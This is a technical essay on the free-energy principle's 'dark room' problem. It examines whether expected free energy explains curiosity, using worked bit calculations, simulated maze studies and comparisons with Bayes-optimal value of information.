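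Fink and Zednik think that a better answer places some expectations in the body. Friston suggested this in the 2012 dialogue by counting an organism's physical form, along with its nervous system, as part of its model of its surroundings. An animal can't revise its need for water the way it can revise its forecast of the weather. But this answer blurs the line between the model and the evidence for it, which Hohwy and others want to keep sharp. Fink and Zednik themselves suggest borrowing cost functions from Bayesian decision theory, which would assign a high cost to living in the dark for an animal not adapted to caves. However, some defenders deliberately avoid cost functions because they want prediction to take their place.

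### Controlled optimism

Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the expectations that get an animal out of the dark room as optimistic. They suggest that during a famine, a person's brain keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the failure of that prediction makes the person look for food. The optimism must be controlled, because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its later expectations.

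Defenders of this reply cite placebo studies, in which people who confidently expect pain relief respond differently even in the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters change how confident they are. These results support the claim that a confident expectation can change the body, but a person who feels less pain after a sugar pill has not gone out to look for anything. Defenders also mention that depression seems to go with greater realism and less motivation. This link is closer to what the reply needs, though it could also arise because unmotivated people have fewer successes to be optimistic about.

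On this account, a goal differs from a belief only in how strongly it resists evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues imagine a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics. That self-image works as a goal while she is confident of it, and becomes more like an ordinary belief when poor results lead her to revise it. Predictions can gain precision through habit or because people adopt them from parents and friends. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being fed. They can explain religious fasts in the same way, since the expectation of drinking can remain while a stronger one overrides it.

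In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfills every innate expectation about the body, but most people would still want to leave. A defender of the theory can add that people also expect to see friends and go on hikes. Sun and Firestone accept that these expectations would get people out, but ask what makes them optimistic. Optimism is roughly predicting that what you want will happen, so an ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation has different optimistic predictions from someone who looks forward to a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory now relies on the desires it was meant to replace.

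In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024), who are sympathetic to the free-energy principle, also think that "optimism" is the wrong word. An agent can expect gloomy outcomes and act to bring them about, and a creature that sought out dark rooms would expect its characteristic states just as much as one that avoided them. A defender can therefore drop the word and keep the expectations. This weakens Sun and Firestone's argument from the meaning of optimism, but the defender still has to explain why a person expects hikes and not meditation.

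Their other argument is harder to answer. Suppose you are going out for the evening and predict that you will drink too much. You might bring less cash or ask your friends to keep an eye on you. But if people act to make their predictions come true, the prediction should make you drink more, and your friends, who now expect it too, should encourage you. Likewise, an investor who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one. A defender of this view could reply that people don't know their own predictions, or that the real prediction is "I'll drink too much or prevent it", but Sun and Firestone find the first reply implausible and doubt that the second covers every case.

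Distinguishing forecasts from preferences solves this problem. Precision doesn't, because you may be very sure that you will drink too much and still try not to. The drinker's forecast gives a high probability to a drunken evening, his preferences give it a low one, and he acts to bring the forecast closer to the preferences. Anyone who uses expected free energy can make this distinction, but it is hard to reconcile with Van de Cruys and colleagues' statement that there is "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs, since the preferences now work much like desires, as Junker and colleagues noted.

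### Desires under another name

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* defines the utility of a state as the logarithm of its prior probability, so anyone can turn a creature's utilities into prior preferences by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. A creature that finds daylight more rewarding than darkness can then be described as finding darkness more surprising. Bruineberg and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it measures the value of an outcome and the value of finding something out in the same unit. A critic can reply that the common unit doesn't show where the utilities came from.

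In computer models, the researcher often sets the agent's expectations by choosing which observations it prefers. Torresan and colleagues report that several projects have used the reward signal from a reinforcement learning task as the preferred observation. They say researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how these preferences should be chosen, although the choice makes a difference. Their study compared four agents navigating a grid. Some had strong preferences for the goal and others weaker ones, and some also had preferences for intermediate places. Intermediate goals gave the best overall performance, but the agents that had them learned less about how their actions changed their position. A theorist who can choose any preferences can therefore choose how much the agent explores.

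If we can attribute any expectations we like to an animal, the theory fits every animal. We can record the proportion of time an animal spends in each state and use these proportions as its model. The divergence between how it lives and what it expects is then zero, whether it explores the world or stays in a dark room. Sun and Firestone raised this worry about explaining charity by a prediction that we will do good deeds. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary psychology does no better when it says that people do charitable things because they want to. If they are right, the two kinds of explanation are equally weak, which gives us no reason to prefer predictions to desires.

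Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that their account is "highly testable" once someone has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, since its behavior should follow from minimizing long-run error. If a researcher specifies a creature's expectations before observing its behavior, perhaps from its physiology, the resulting prediction can turn out to be wrong. Vision scientists do something similar when they infer from how people see shaded shapes that the visual system expects light to come from above, and can then use that expectation to explain other illusions. For the dark room, a researcher might raise day-active animals in darkness and then let them choose between dark and light. They should prefer the dark if their expectations came from experience, and the light if evolution had fixed them. Either result would count against one form of the reply, provided that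 its defenders had said beforehand which form they held.

### Judging a framework by its models

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different answer to the objection that the free-energy principle is empty. They call the principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis", and say that its value lies in the testable hypotheses it produces, such as models of eye movements and of reinforcement learning. They add that different mathematical forms of expected free energy should lead to different behavior, so experiments could tell them apart.

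Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever". They write that no one could refute reinforcement as a hypothesis either, but critics could refute the claim that it explains everything people do. They ask which mental phenomena the framework is useful for. A successful model of eye movements is evidence that it is useful there, but doesn't show that a prediction makes a person leave a dark room or give to charity. Klein adds in his letter that a precise mathematical description of a phenomenon may still be wrong about the mechanism. He points out that Chomsky himself came to think that a theory of syntax must respect the biology behind language as well as give the right sentences. By the same standard, a model of the dark room would have to show how a brain stores the expectation of daylight and keeps experience from changing it.

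### Expecting the room to change

Hohwy's variant of the reply doesn't require darkness to be improbable from the start. An animal may settle in a dark room strongly expecting that staying there will keep its surprise low. But it also believes that the world is volatile, so its confidence in that expectation falls over time. In Fisher and Hohwy's version, the agent grows more and more uncertain about the dark room and then leaves. They connect the belief in volatility with the second law of thermodynamics, by which order tends to decay. Hohwy and others have used the same idea to model binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience alternates between them although neither picture changes.

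This reply works only if the animal expects a change to become more likely with each step. Suppose it thinks the room has a 1% chance of changing at the first step, 2% at the second, and so on. Continued darkness is hardly surprising at first, but by the 88th step the animal gives it a probability of only 12%. Staying in the dark is then more surprising than the 3.0 bits of daylight, so the animal leaves. If the animal thought the chance was 1% at every step, another step of darkness would always carry 0.01 bits of surprise, and the animal would never have a reason to leave.

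An animal that learned from its stay would lower its estimate of the chance of change. If it began with no idea how volatile the room was, then after 87 dark steps it should put the chance of a change at the next step at about 1%. So Hohwy's variant also depends on an expectation that doesn't change with the evidence, although it needs only one general expectation instead of many particular ones. The variant is strongest in an ordinary dark room, where the animal's growing hunger confirms that things change. In the Homeostatic Room nothing confirms this, and the animal would have to keep believing that things change despite everything it observed.

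### Models that need not be accurate

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the dark room with a simulated agent based on active inference. They propose that the paradox arises mainly from a long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. They consider this belief a legacy of cognitivism, the tradition that explains thinking as computation on internal representations.

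If an animal's aim is to have an accurate model, an empty room suits it well, since there is almost nothing to get wrong. But a model can be useful because it is inaccurate. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C could be said to predict, falsely, that the room is at 20 °C, and the heating comes on because the prediction is false. Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar point when they compare an agent with preferences to a "crooked scientist", who expects certain results and interferes with the world until they appear.

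A critic will want to know where a creature's expectations come from, and may think that some of them are simply goals. An animal also needs some accuracy, as Bruineberg and colleagues' own simulation illustrates. Their agent had to cross a grid of 64 squares to a target while avoiding closed squares, which it could recognize only by stepping on them. From the start it expected to reach the target, though this expectation was false when it set out. It also learned which squares were closed, and by the fourth trial it was following a clear path. It needed the false expectation to prefer the target to any other open square, and an accurate map to stop stepping on closed ones.

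## The reply that free-energy minimizers seek information

The day animal leaves the dark because it expects daylight, but this expectation gives it no reason to explore once it is outside. To explain exploration, defenders of the free-energy principle argue that an agent that plans ahead to keep its free energy low will look for information, even if this temporarily brings more surprise. Their argument depends on expected free energy, the score that active-inference agents use to compare courses of action.

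### A score for observations not yet made

An agent can calculate free energy only for an observation it has already made. Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, give the example of an agent that expects an apple and sees an orange. It can remove this existing mismatch by changing its belief or by moving its gaze to an apple. To choose between plans, however, the agent must predict observations it hasn't made yet and average each plan's score over those predictions.

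Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, define the expected free energy of a plan π at a future time step. In bits, and leaving out the model's parameters for now, the definition is

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\log_2 q(s\mid\pi)-\log_2 p(o,s\mid\pi)\big]$$

This resembles the formula for free energy, with two differences. The average now runs over the observations that the agent predicts as well as over hidden states, and *q(s|π)* is the agent's belief before it has made the observation. The agent's preferences enter through *p(o,s|π)*. If we write this as the preferred probability of the observation, *p(o|C)*, times the belief that the agent would hold after making it, *q(s|o,π)*, the score becomes

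$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(o\mid C)\big]-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]$$

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations relative to the agent's preferences. Its negative is the plan's pragmatic value, also called extrinsic or instrumental value. The divergence in the second term measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs, so its average is the information gain, or epistemic value. Lower scores are better, so a plan scores better when it is expected to lead to preferred observations or to information.

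In ordinary free energy, the divergence term penalizes the agent for holding the wrong belief after an observation. In expected free energy, a divergence term has a minus sign, so it rewards the agent for changing its belief. Critics dispute whether the theory justifies this change of sign, but the formula is clear enough to test.

Taniguchi and colleagues use the information term to explain why someone who wants an apple might first ask for the address of the best apple shop. Asking doesn't produce an apple, so without this term it would be no better than any other action that doesn't produce one. The answer removes uncertainty about where to go, whereas looking at another identical corridor in a shopping mall does not.

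### States and parameters, risk and ambiguity

An agent can be ignorant of the current state of the world or of the rules by which the world works. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, illustrate the difference with a cup of tea. Someone who wonders whether there is milk in it is uncertain about a hidden state. Someone who has never tasted tea with milk is uncertain about a parameter, because she doesn't know what the state "milky tea" tastes like. Writing θ for the parameters, the full score is

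$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{cost}}-\underbrace{I(o;s)}_{\text{gain about states}}-\underbrace{I(o;\theta\mid s)}_{\text{gain about parameters}}$$

Information about a state can go out of date, since the next cup may have no milk, but information about a parameter stays useful for as long as the rule holds. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call the attraction of information about states salience and the attraction of information about parameters novelty.

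Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, notes that objectives from economics, machine learning and psychology are special cases of expected free energy. For example, an agent with nothing left to learn maximizes expected utility, with utility defined as the logarithm of a preference. An agent that prefers all observations equally maximizes information gain.

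We can also divide the score in another way. Information gain is expected surprise minus its irreducible part. Substituting this into the score and collecting the terms gives

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H[o\mid s,\theta]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the same divergence that Torresan and colleagues used to compare plans. Ambiguity is the expected irreducible surprise, calculated as if the agent knew both the state and the parameters. The two versions of the score are always equal, but the second makes it easier to see that expected free energy penalizes plans whose outcomes depend on pure chance.

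### Scores for the three rooms

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 1/2 to darkness, 1/8 to each of the two readings in the box room, and 1/32 to each of the eight images in the noise room. These add up to one. The scores below are in bits, for a single step with the switch in the box room not yet pressed.

| Room | Cost | Information gain | Score | Risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
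| Dark room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box room | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise room | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent stays in the dark because pressing a switch would give it only 1 bit of information, while the penalty for the reading is 2 bits higher than for darkness. The noise room ranks last. It has the same risk as the box room, so its 3 bits of ambiguity account for the entire difference between them.

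If the preferences are 1/8 for darkness, 5/16 for each reading and 1/32 for each image, the scores are 3 bits for the dark room, 0.68 for the box room and 5 for the noise room, so the agent goes to the box room. It would do so even without the information term, because the box room would then score 1.68 bits, still below the dark room's 3. The information term doesn't favor the noise room for either agent, and the rest of the choice depends on their preferences.

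The information gain changes the decision only when the agent prefers darkness to a reading, but by less than 1 bit. Two more sets of preferences show this.

| Preference for darkness, each reading, each image | Dark room | Box room, new switch | Noise room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3/8, 1/4, 1/64 | 1.42 | 1 | 6 |
| 1/11 for every observation | 3.46 | 2.46 | 3.46 |
| 1/8, 5/16, 1/32 | 3 | 0.68 | 5 |

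The agent in the second row likes darkness best, but is curious enough to leave it. If it could move freely between the rooms, it would press each of the four switches once and then return to the dark, since the penalty is 2 bits for a reading it already knows and 1.42 for darkness. If it had to stay in one room, it would choose the box room for stays of up to six steps and the dark room for longer ones, because the information runs out after four presses while the preferences apply at every step.

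The agent in the third row has no preferences. It goes to the box room first, and once it knows all four readings, it is indifferent between the three rooms, so it would watch the noisy screen as readily as it would sit in the dark.

The agent's choice also depends on how sharp its preferences are. If we square the probabilities in the second row and rescale them to add up to one, the agent still ranks the observations in the same order, but the dark room now scores 0.93 and the box room 1.10, so it stays in the dark room. This agrees with *Resilience and active inference*, which says that agents that have very precise preferences, or that know their environment well, are guided more by what they prefer than by what they could learn.

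An earlier version of the theory, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, scores a plan by risk alone and leaves out ambiguity. The paper shows that minimizing risk amounts to maximizing expected utility plus the entropy of the outcomes. When outcomes are about equally desirable, such an agent tries to visit all of them, which the paper uses to explain why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. But entropy includes uncertainty due to chance as well as uncertainty due to ignorance. With the first set of preferences, this agent would be indifferent between the box room and the noise room, because both have 2 bits of risk. With the last set, it would rank the noise room above the dark room.

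### Rats in simulated mazes

Friston, Rigoli and colleagues tested the full score with a simulated rat in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). The rat starts at the center of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms contains food, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat can move only twice and can't leave an upper arm after entering it, so its best plan is to read the cue first and then collect the food. The researchers compared this rat with one that maximized expected utility alone and one that minimized risk alone. The rat with the full score went to the cue first and found the food more reliably than the other two.

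The result shows that the information term can lead an agent to useful information, but an agent doesn't need the term to solve the maze. A rat that could plan to read the cue and then go where it pointed would see that this plan yields more food than guessing, and could choose it for its utility alone. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting*, also caution that the information terms count as exploration bonuses only under certain conditions, and suggest interpreting them instead as the costs of processing information.

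Schwartenbeck and colleagues built mazes that separate the two kinds of information. In one, the left arm always contains a small reward. The right arm contains either a large reward or nothing, and the rat doesn't know the odds. The researchers set the rat's preferences so that it expected a large reward about 55 times as strongly as remaining at the start. With these preferences, a rat that knew the odds should choose the right arm only if it contained the large reward more than two-thirds of the time.

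When the risky arm paid half the time, the rat tried it repeatedly for about ten trials, estimated the odds correctly, and then preferred the safe arm. When the risky arm paid 75% of the time, the rat learned this and kept choosing it. The researchers then removed the term for information about parameters. Without this term, a rat that chose with little randomness never learned that the risky arm was better, while one that often chose at random learned this slowly and developed only a weak preference for the arm.

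So a rat may seek an arm when it doesn't know the odds and avoid the same arm once it knows they are even. The bent coin differs in the same way from a coin known to be fair.

In another maze, the risky arm gave a reward either 75% or 25% of the time, and a cue showed which. When the odds changed at random from trial to trial, the rat read the cue on every trial. When the odds stayed the same, it read the cue for about the first third of the 32 trials and then went straight to the risky arm.

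The researchers also compared three agents with the same preferences over outcomes. One valued information only about states, another valued information only about parameters, and the third valued neither kind but often chose at random. The risky arm gave a reward either 85% or 15% of the time. A large reward was four food pellets and a small reward was one.

| Maze | Counts information about states | Counts information about parameters | Chooses at random more often |
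|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, fixed odds | Always takes the safe arm | Learns the odds quickly | Learns the odds slowly |
| Cue, odds change every trial | Reads the cue first and earns the most | Learns nothing it can use on the next trial | Earns less than the cue reader |
| Cue, fixed odds | Reads the cue until it is sure of the odds | Tries the risky arm until it is sure of the odds | Earns less than both |

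The agent that counts only information about states does badly without a cue, because it treats an arm with unknown odds as if it were random, and so counts its own ignorance as ambiguity. Counting information about parameters corrects this, but the agent that did so had no advantage when the risky arm gave a reward only 15% of the time, because the safe arm was then the best choice from the start.

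The maze where the odds keep changing also shows how an agent with this score might get stuck in front of noise. The rat keeps checking the cue because each reading tells it about a new state. This is sensible when food depends on the answer. But Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that the credit for information doesn't depend on utility, so a state can interest the agent even if it has no connection to reward.

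We assumed that the agent in the noise room treats each image as a random draw with no hidden state behind it. If its model had a hidden state for "which image the screen is showing", every look would give it 3 bits of information about that state. With the first set of preferences, the noise room's score would then fall from 5 bits to 2, the same as an untried switch in the box room. After four presses, the box room would offer only known readings, which score 3, while the noise room would stay at 2 forever. The agent would still prefer the dark room, but if the dark room were locked, it would end up watching the noise. So an agent that minimizes expected free energy ignores noise only if its model classifies it as noise.

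These mazes are small enough for the agent to score every plan. Tschantz and colleagues applied the same score to three simulated control tasks, using neural networks to predict what would happen and how uncertain the predictions were. At each step, their agent draws 1,000 possible sequences of 12 actions, scores them, and adjusts its search towards the best 100. It repeats this ten times before acting. They report that it needed about a tenth as much experience as a strong model-free method, which learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their consequences. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from seeking information, because planning with a learned model would also reduce the experience needed.

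### Curiosity in the service of low surprise

Seth and colleagues use expected free energy to answer Sun and Firestone. They argue that an agent has to keep its surprise low over a long period, and that its actions affect what it will observe later. The better it knows the world, the better it can choose actions that lead to the observations it expects. To keep future surprise low, the agent must therefore be "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present". They add that the information term in expected free energy arises from the mathematics when an agent plans over sequences of observations, and isn't "bolted on ad hoc".

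They are right to emphasize action, since exploration lowers total surprise only if the agent acts differently as a result. But this argument supports curiosity only about things that help the agent act. Suppose the readings in the box room have no bearing on anything outside it. An agent that cared only about future surprise would gain nothing by learning them, but expected free energy still assigns 4 bits of value to learning them. The formula therefore makes the agent more curious than the argument justifies.

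Seth and colleagues also write that such agents are "intrinsically drawn towards novel experiences (and thus out of Dark Rooms)". But whether they leave depends on their preferences. The first agent in our example stays in the dark even though it could learn 4 bits next door. A defender can reply that no real animal prefers darkness so strongly, but that returns to the earlier reply about what a creature expects. Information then adds a further push when the preferences are nearly balanced.

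### Predictions about animals

In response to the charge that they merely redefine surprise, Seth and colleagues point to the specific predictions of models with this score, for instance about how an agent's beliefs become biased while it learns. Friston and colleagues make a similar defense in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They compare their principle to the principle of least action in physics, which isn't a guide to throwing a ball.

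In a typical experiment that Schwartenbeck and colleagues discuss, an animal chooses between two options that both give a reward after a delay. One option also shows a signal during the delay that reveals what the reward will be. The signal doesn't bring the reward sooner or change it, so an agent interested only in food should ignore it. But pigeons prefer a signaled option that gives two pellets on average to one that reliably gives three, and researchers have found similar preferences in starlings, rats, monkeys and humans. This fits a score that adds information to reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention that it might also mean animals enjoy anticipating a reward they know is coming.

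Because the formula adds information to reward, it also predicts that the preference for the informative option will be the same whether both options offer one pellet or ten. But Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys preferred the informative option more strongly when more water was at stake. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this result only by also assuming that the agent chooses less randomly when the rewards are larger. The assumption is plausible, since larger rewards attract more attention, but they introduced it to fit data they already had. They do make a new prediction, that if an experimenter disrupted the dopamine input to trained monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that represents the value of options, would respond to reward and information as a simple sum.

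In experiments on exploration, people value information more when they have more choices left to make. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that their framework doesn't predict this, and suggest that a later version might discount information. This gap is surprising in a theory in which curiosity is supposed to help in the long run. If information is valuable because it improves later choices, it should be worth more when there are more of them.

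### Rollercoasters and poetry again

Seth and colleagues ask whether their approach will extend to Sun and Firestone's examples of riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, and answer, "In the details, perhaps not". They don't regard this as a failure of the framework, and they describe these behaviors as distinctive but rare. However, Sun and Firestone also listed dancing and giving to charity, which are not rare.

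They may have conceded more than they needed to. Expected free energy rewards any information, useful or not, so it can explain why someone tries a rollercoaster once or reads a new poem. It has more trouble explaining the tenth ride, when little is left to learn and the score can favor going again only if the rider's preferences already give rollercoasters a high probability.

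## Whether curiosity follows from minimizing free energy or is added to it

Any designer can make an agent curious by rewarding it for gaining information. The free-energy principle would explain curiosity only if minimizing free energy alone necessarily gave an agent this reward. Seth and colleagues think it does, saying that the term that rewards information comes from the mathematics of planning. Their critics think theorists added the term.

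### Two ways to extend free energy into the future

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the claim that everything in an organism, including whatever selects its plans, changes so as to lower its free energy. Expecting to choose plans with high free energy would be inconsistent with this claim, so the organism must expect to choose plans that keep its free energy low. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this argument doesn't establish what the free energy of a future observation is.

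They require two things of it. It should measure how far the agent's belief after the observation diverges from its generative model, as ordinary free energy does. On average, it should also never be smaller than surprise, because keeping surprise low is the reason for minimizing free energy in the first place. They call the score that meets both requirements the free energy of the future:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\log_2 q(s\mid o,\pi)-\log_2 p(o,s\mid\pi)\big]$$

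Expected free energy has the same formula except that it uses *q(s|π)*, the agent's belief before the observation, in place of *q(s|o,π)*. The difference between the two scores is exactly the information gain:

$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)-I(o;s)$$

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term in expected free energy is there "by construction". The free energy of the future can't fall below the surprise that the agent expects relative to its preferences, so lowering it limits that surprise. Expected free energy subtracts the information gain, which puts it below this surprise unless the error in the agent's approximate beliefs outweighs the gain. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by finding more to learn, without reducing that surprise.

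If the generative model contains only forecasts and no preferences, and the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the free energy of the future equals expected surprise, so the agent minimizes surprise and stays in the dark room. If the model contains preferences, the score measures how poorly the predicted observations match them and gives no credit for information. Millidge and colleagues say that the score discourages exploration. This is right when two plans' observations would be equally predictable to someone who knew the hidden states, because the plan that teaches the agent more then has the worse score.

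"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes keeping the curiosity but justifying it differently. Its alternative, the free energy of the expected future, measures how far the agent's predictions diverge from what it wants to happen, counting hidden states as well as observations. It contains the same information gain as expected free energy, with the same sign. Unlike expected free energy, it also reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could perceive and plan with one quantity.

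However, the new score equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, which leaves only risk. The table shows the effect on an agent that prefers all eleven possible observations equally. Lower scores are better.

| Score, in bits for one step | Dark room | Box room, new switch | Noise room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Expected free energy | 3.46 | 2.46 | 3.46 |
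| Free energy of the expected future | 3.46 | 2.46 | 0.46 |

An agent that minimizes the free energy of the future has no preference about where it goes. If it minimizes expected free energy instead, it presses a switch, and if it minimizes the free energy of the expected future, it watches random images. Millidge and colleagues welcome the last objective's pull towards uncertain outcomes as an extra exploratory term, but in the noise room it recreates the noisy-TV problem.

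### Putting curiosity into the agent's priors

Defenders have answered by changing the generative model. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), planning arises when an agent has a prior that favors paths with low expected free energy. The paper takes the form of expected free energy from the path-integral formulation of the free-energy principle, which applies methods from physics to the paths a system can follow over time. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that this derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

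Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, offer a derivation that needs no physics. They minimize ordinary free energy, but multiply the generative model by the agent's preferences and by three "epistemic priors":

- A plan receives more weight the less certain the agent is about which states it will lead to.
- A state receives more weight the more predictable the observations are there.
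- An observation in a given state receives more weight the more it would change the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters.

If the priors have exactly the specified form, minimizing ordinary free energy amounts to choosing plans by their expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. In the three rooms, the priors give a weight of 2 to pressing a new switch, 1 to the dark room and 1/8 to the noise room. If the agent's model treats the image on the screen as a hidden state, the noise room's weight rises to 8.

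The theorem shows that the two calculations agree once the agent has these priors, but not that an agent must have them. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) makes the priors' contribution clearer by proving that the free energy of the enlarged model equals the free energy of the original model plus entropy corrections. It also shows that proper planning needs a further "planning correction". Ordinary free energy rewards an agent for keeping its choice of action random, and the planning correction cancels this reward (*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, 2026). In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both kinds of correction did better than agents that lacked one of them.

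The two sides largely agree on the algebra. Millidge and colleagues subtract information gain from the score, while Nuijten and colleagues put it into the priors, and both find that ordinary free energy for an unaltered model doesn't produce curiosity. A defender of the priors can reply that every planner needs some prior over its plans, and that treating all plans alike is also a choice. That is fair, but the epistemic priors are unusual because they depend on the agent's current beliefs. They change whenever the agent learns something, just as a bonus for information would, whereas a prior about the weather stays the same while the agent works out whether it rained. A theorist who uses epistemic priors to explain curiosity still has to say why organisms have them. Evolution probably supplied them, as it supplied the day animal's expectation of daylight.

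The formulas also differ in how they measure risk. Nuijten and colleagues measure it over hidden states, whereas many other papers measure it over observations. We can convert freely between the two versions only if the agent's model could produce its preferences for observations from some mixture of states. According to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, only a limited class of preferences meets this condition. In the noise room, for example, every image has a probability of 1/8 whatever the agent believes, so no mixture of states would match a preference for one image over the others.

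### What a map is worth to a surprise minimizer

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, repeat the argument that exploring now lowers surprise in the long run. This argument doesn't depend on any of the scores above, and Millidge and colleagues don't rule it out. Their analysis treats each future time step separately, and they suspect that a proper account of exploration has to link the steps, so that what the agent learns now improves what it does later.

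The earlier example of the unlabeled doors can test this, with a map in place of the sign. Suppose an agent in a dark room must later walk ten steps down one of two corridors, one dark and one showing random images. As before, it expects 16 bits of surprise without the map and 1 bit with it. This result holds only if the agent has to go and can choose its corridor.

| The agent's situation | Expected surprise without the map | Expected surprise with the map |
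|---|---|---|
| It must walk and can choose its corridor | 16 bits | 1 bit |
| It must walk and a guard always sends it left | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| It has a 1 in 4 chance of having to walk, and can then choose | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| It has a 1 in 20 chance of having to walk, and can then choose | 0.8 bits | 1 bit |
| It can stay in the dark forever | 0 bits | 1 bit |

(The rows with a 1 in 4 and a 1 in 20 chance leave out the surprise of learning whether it has to walk, which is the same with or without the map.)

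The guard makes the map useless, because the agent walks down the same corridor whether it learns which one it faces before setting out or on the first step. For an agent that can choose, reading the map is worthwhile if the chance of having to walk is above 1 in 16. This threshold falls as the corridor gets longer, and is below 1% if the corridor has more than 66 steps. An agent that can stay in the dark forever gains nothing by reading the map.

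Long-run minimization therefore produces curiosity when the world is likely to disturb the agent and when knowledge lets the agent influence what happens to it. Both conditions often hold for animals, which get hungry, meet predators and can usually choose where to go. They also hold for SMiRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards agents for low surprise in unstable environments. A defender can fairly say that the agent in the last row of the table has no counterpart in nature. But once that agent has read the map, it has no reason to look at anything else.

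Expected free energy credits the map with 1 bit in every row of the table, because the map always answers one question with two equally likely answers. This is too much for the agent that can stay in the dark and for the one that the guard sends left. It is far too little for the agent that chooses its own corridor, because the map saves that agent 15 bits.

### Comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy

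Decision theorists have a standard way to value the map by what it saves. A Bayes-optimal agent considers each possible observation, how it would change the agent's beliefs, and what the agent would then do. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. It needs no bonus for information, because expected reward already includes the benefit of the better choices that information often leads to. Wei builds on Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information, the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. This value is never negative, because an optimal decision maker can't expect to do worse by knowing more.

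Wei compares this agent with a naive planner that expects to learn nothing along the way. The planner calculates that reading the map and then turning left leads to the images half the time, and so does reading it and then turning right. It never considers turning whichever way the map indicates, so it finds no use for the map. Standard expected free energy also leaves out this option, because it scores fixed sequences of actions, but its information term partly makes up for the omission. Suppose that, under the agent's preferences, a step with images is 3 bits worse than a step in the dark. To read the map, the Bayes-optimal agent would accept a loss of up to 15 bits, an agent that uses expected free energy would accept up to 1 bit, and the naive planner would accept none.

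Wei proves a general result of this kind, with upper limits on how much less reward the naive planner and the expected-free-energy agent can earn than the Bayes-optimal agent. The limit is lower for the expected-free-energy agent, but the improvement is modest over long horizons. If no reward exceeds 1 per step and each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, the information term lowers the part of the limit that depends on information by one ninth. If each step's reward counts only 1% less, the term lowers this part by about 1%.

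These are limits on the worst case, so they don't show that the expected-free-energy agent will earn more in any particular task. Wei's proof also assumes that every step brings an information gain of at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), but the map and the switches provide only 1 bit each. It further assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough for the reward from knowing more to outweigh the information it gives up. If they are too weak, Wei warns, the agent may become "distracted" by gathering information and neglect its task.

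Sophisticated inference, a later version of the theory, removes the blind spot by letting the agent plan for what it will have learned. The agent's plans already account for the map's value, so the information term adds value that a Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't count. Sharper preferences give information less weight, as in the three rooms, and Wei shows that in the limit the agent becomes a pure reward maximizer. The information term therefore helps a shortsighted planner but may distract one that plans well, unless we value knowledge for its own sake.

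### Agents that slid back towards certainty

An approximation can remove curiosity from an agent that was designed to have it. In *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing: the Outcome-blind Certainty Seeker* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021), the agent treats all its hidden variables as independent of one another, a common way to make the calculations manageable. This simplifies expected free energy so much that the agent seeks unambiguous states and ignores whether it prefers the outcomes.

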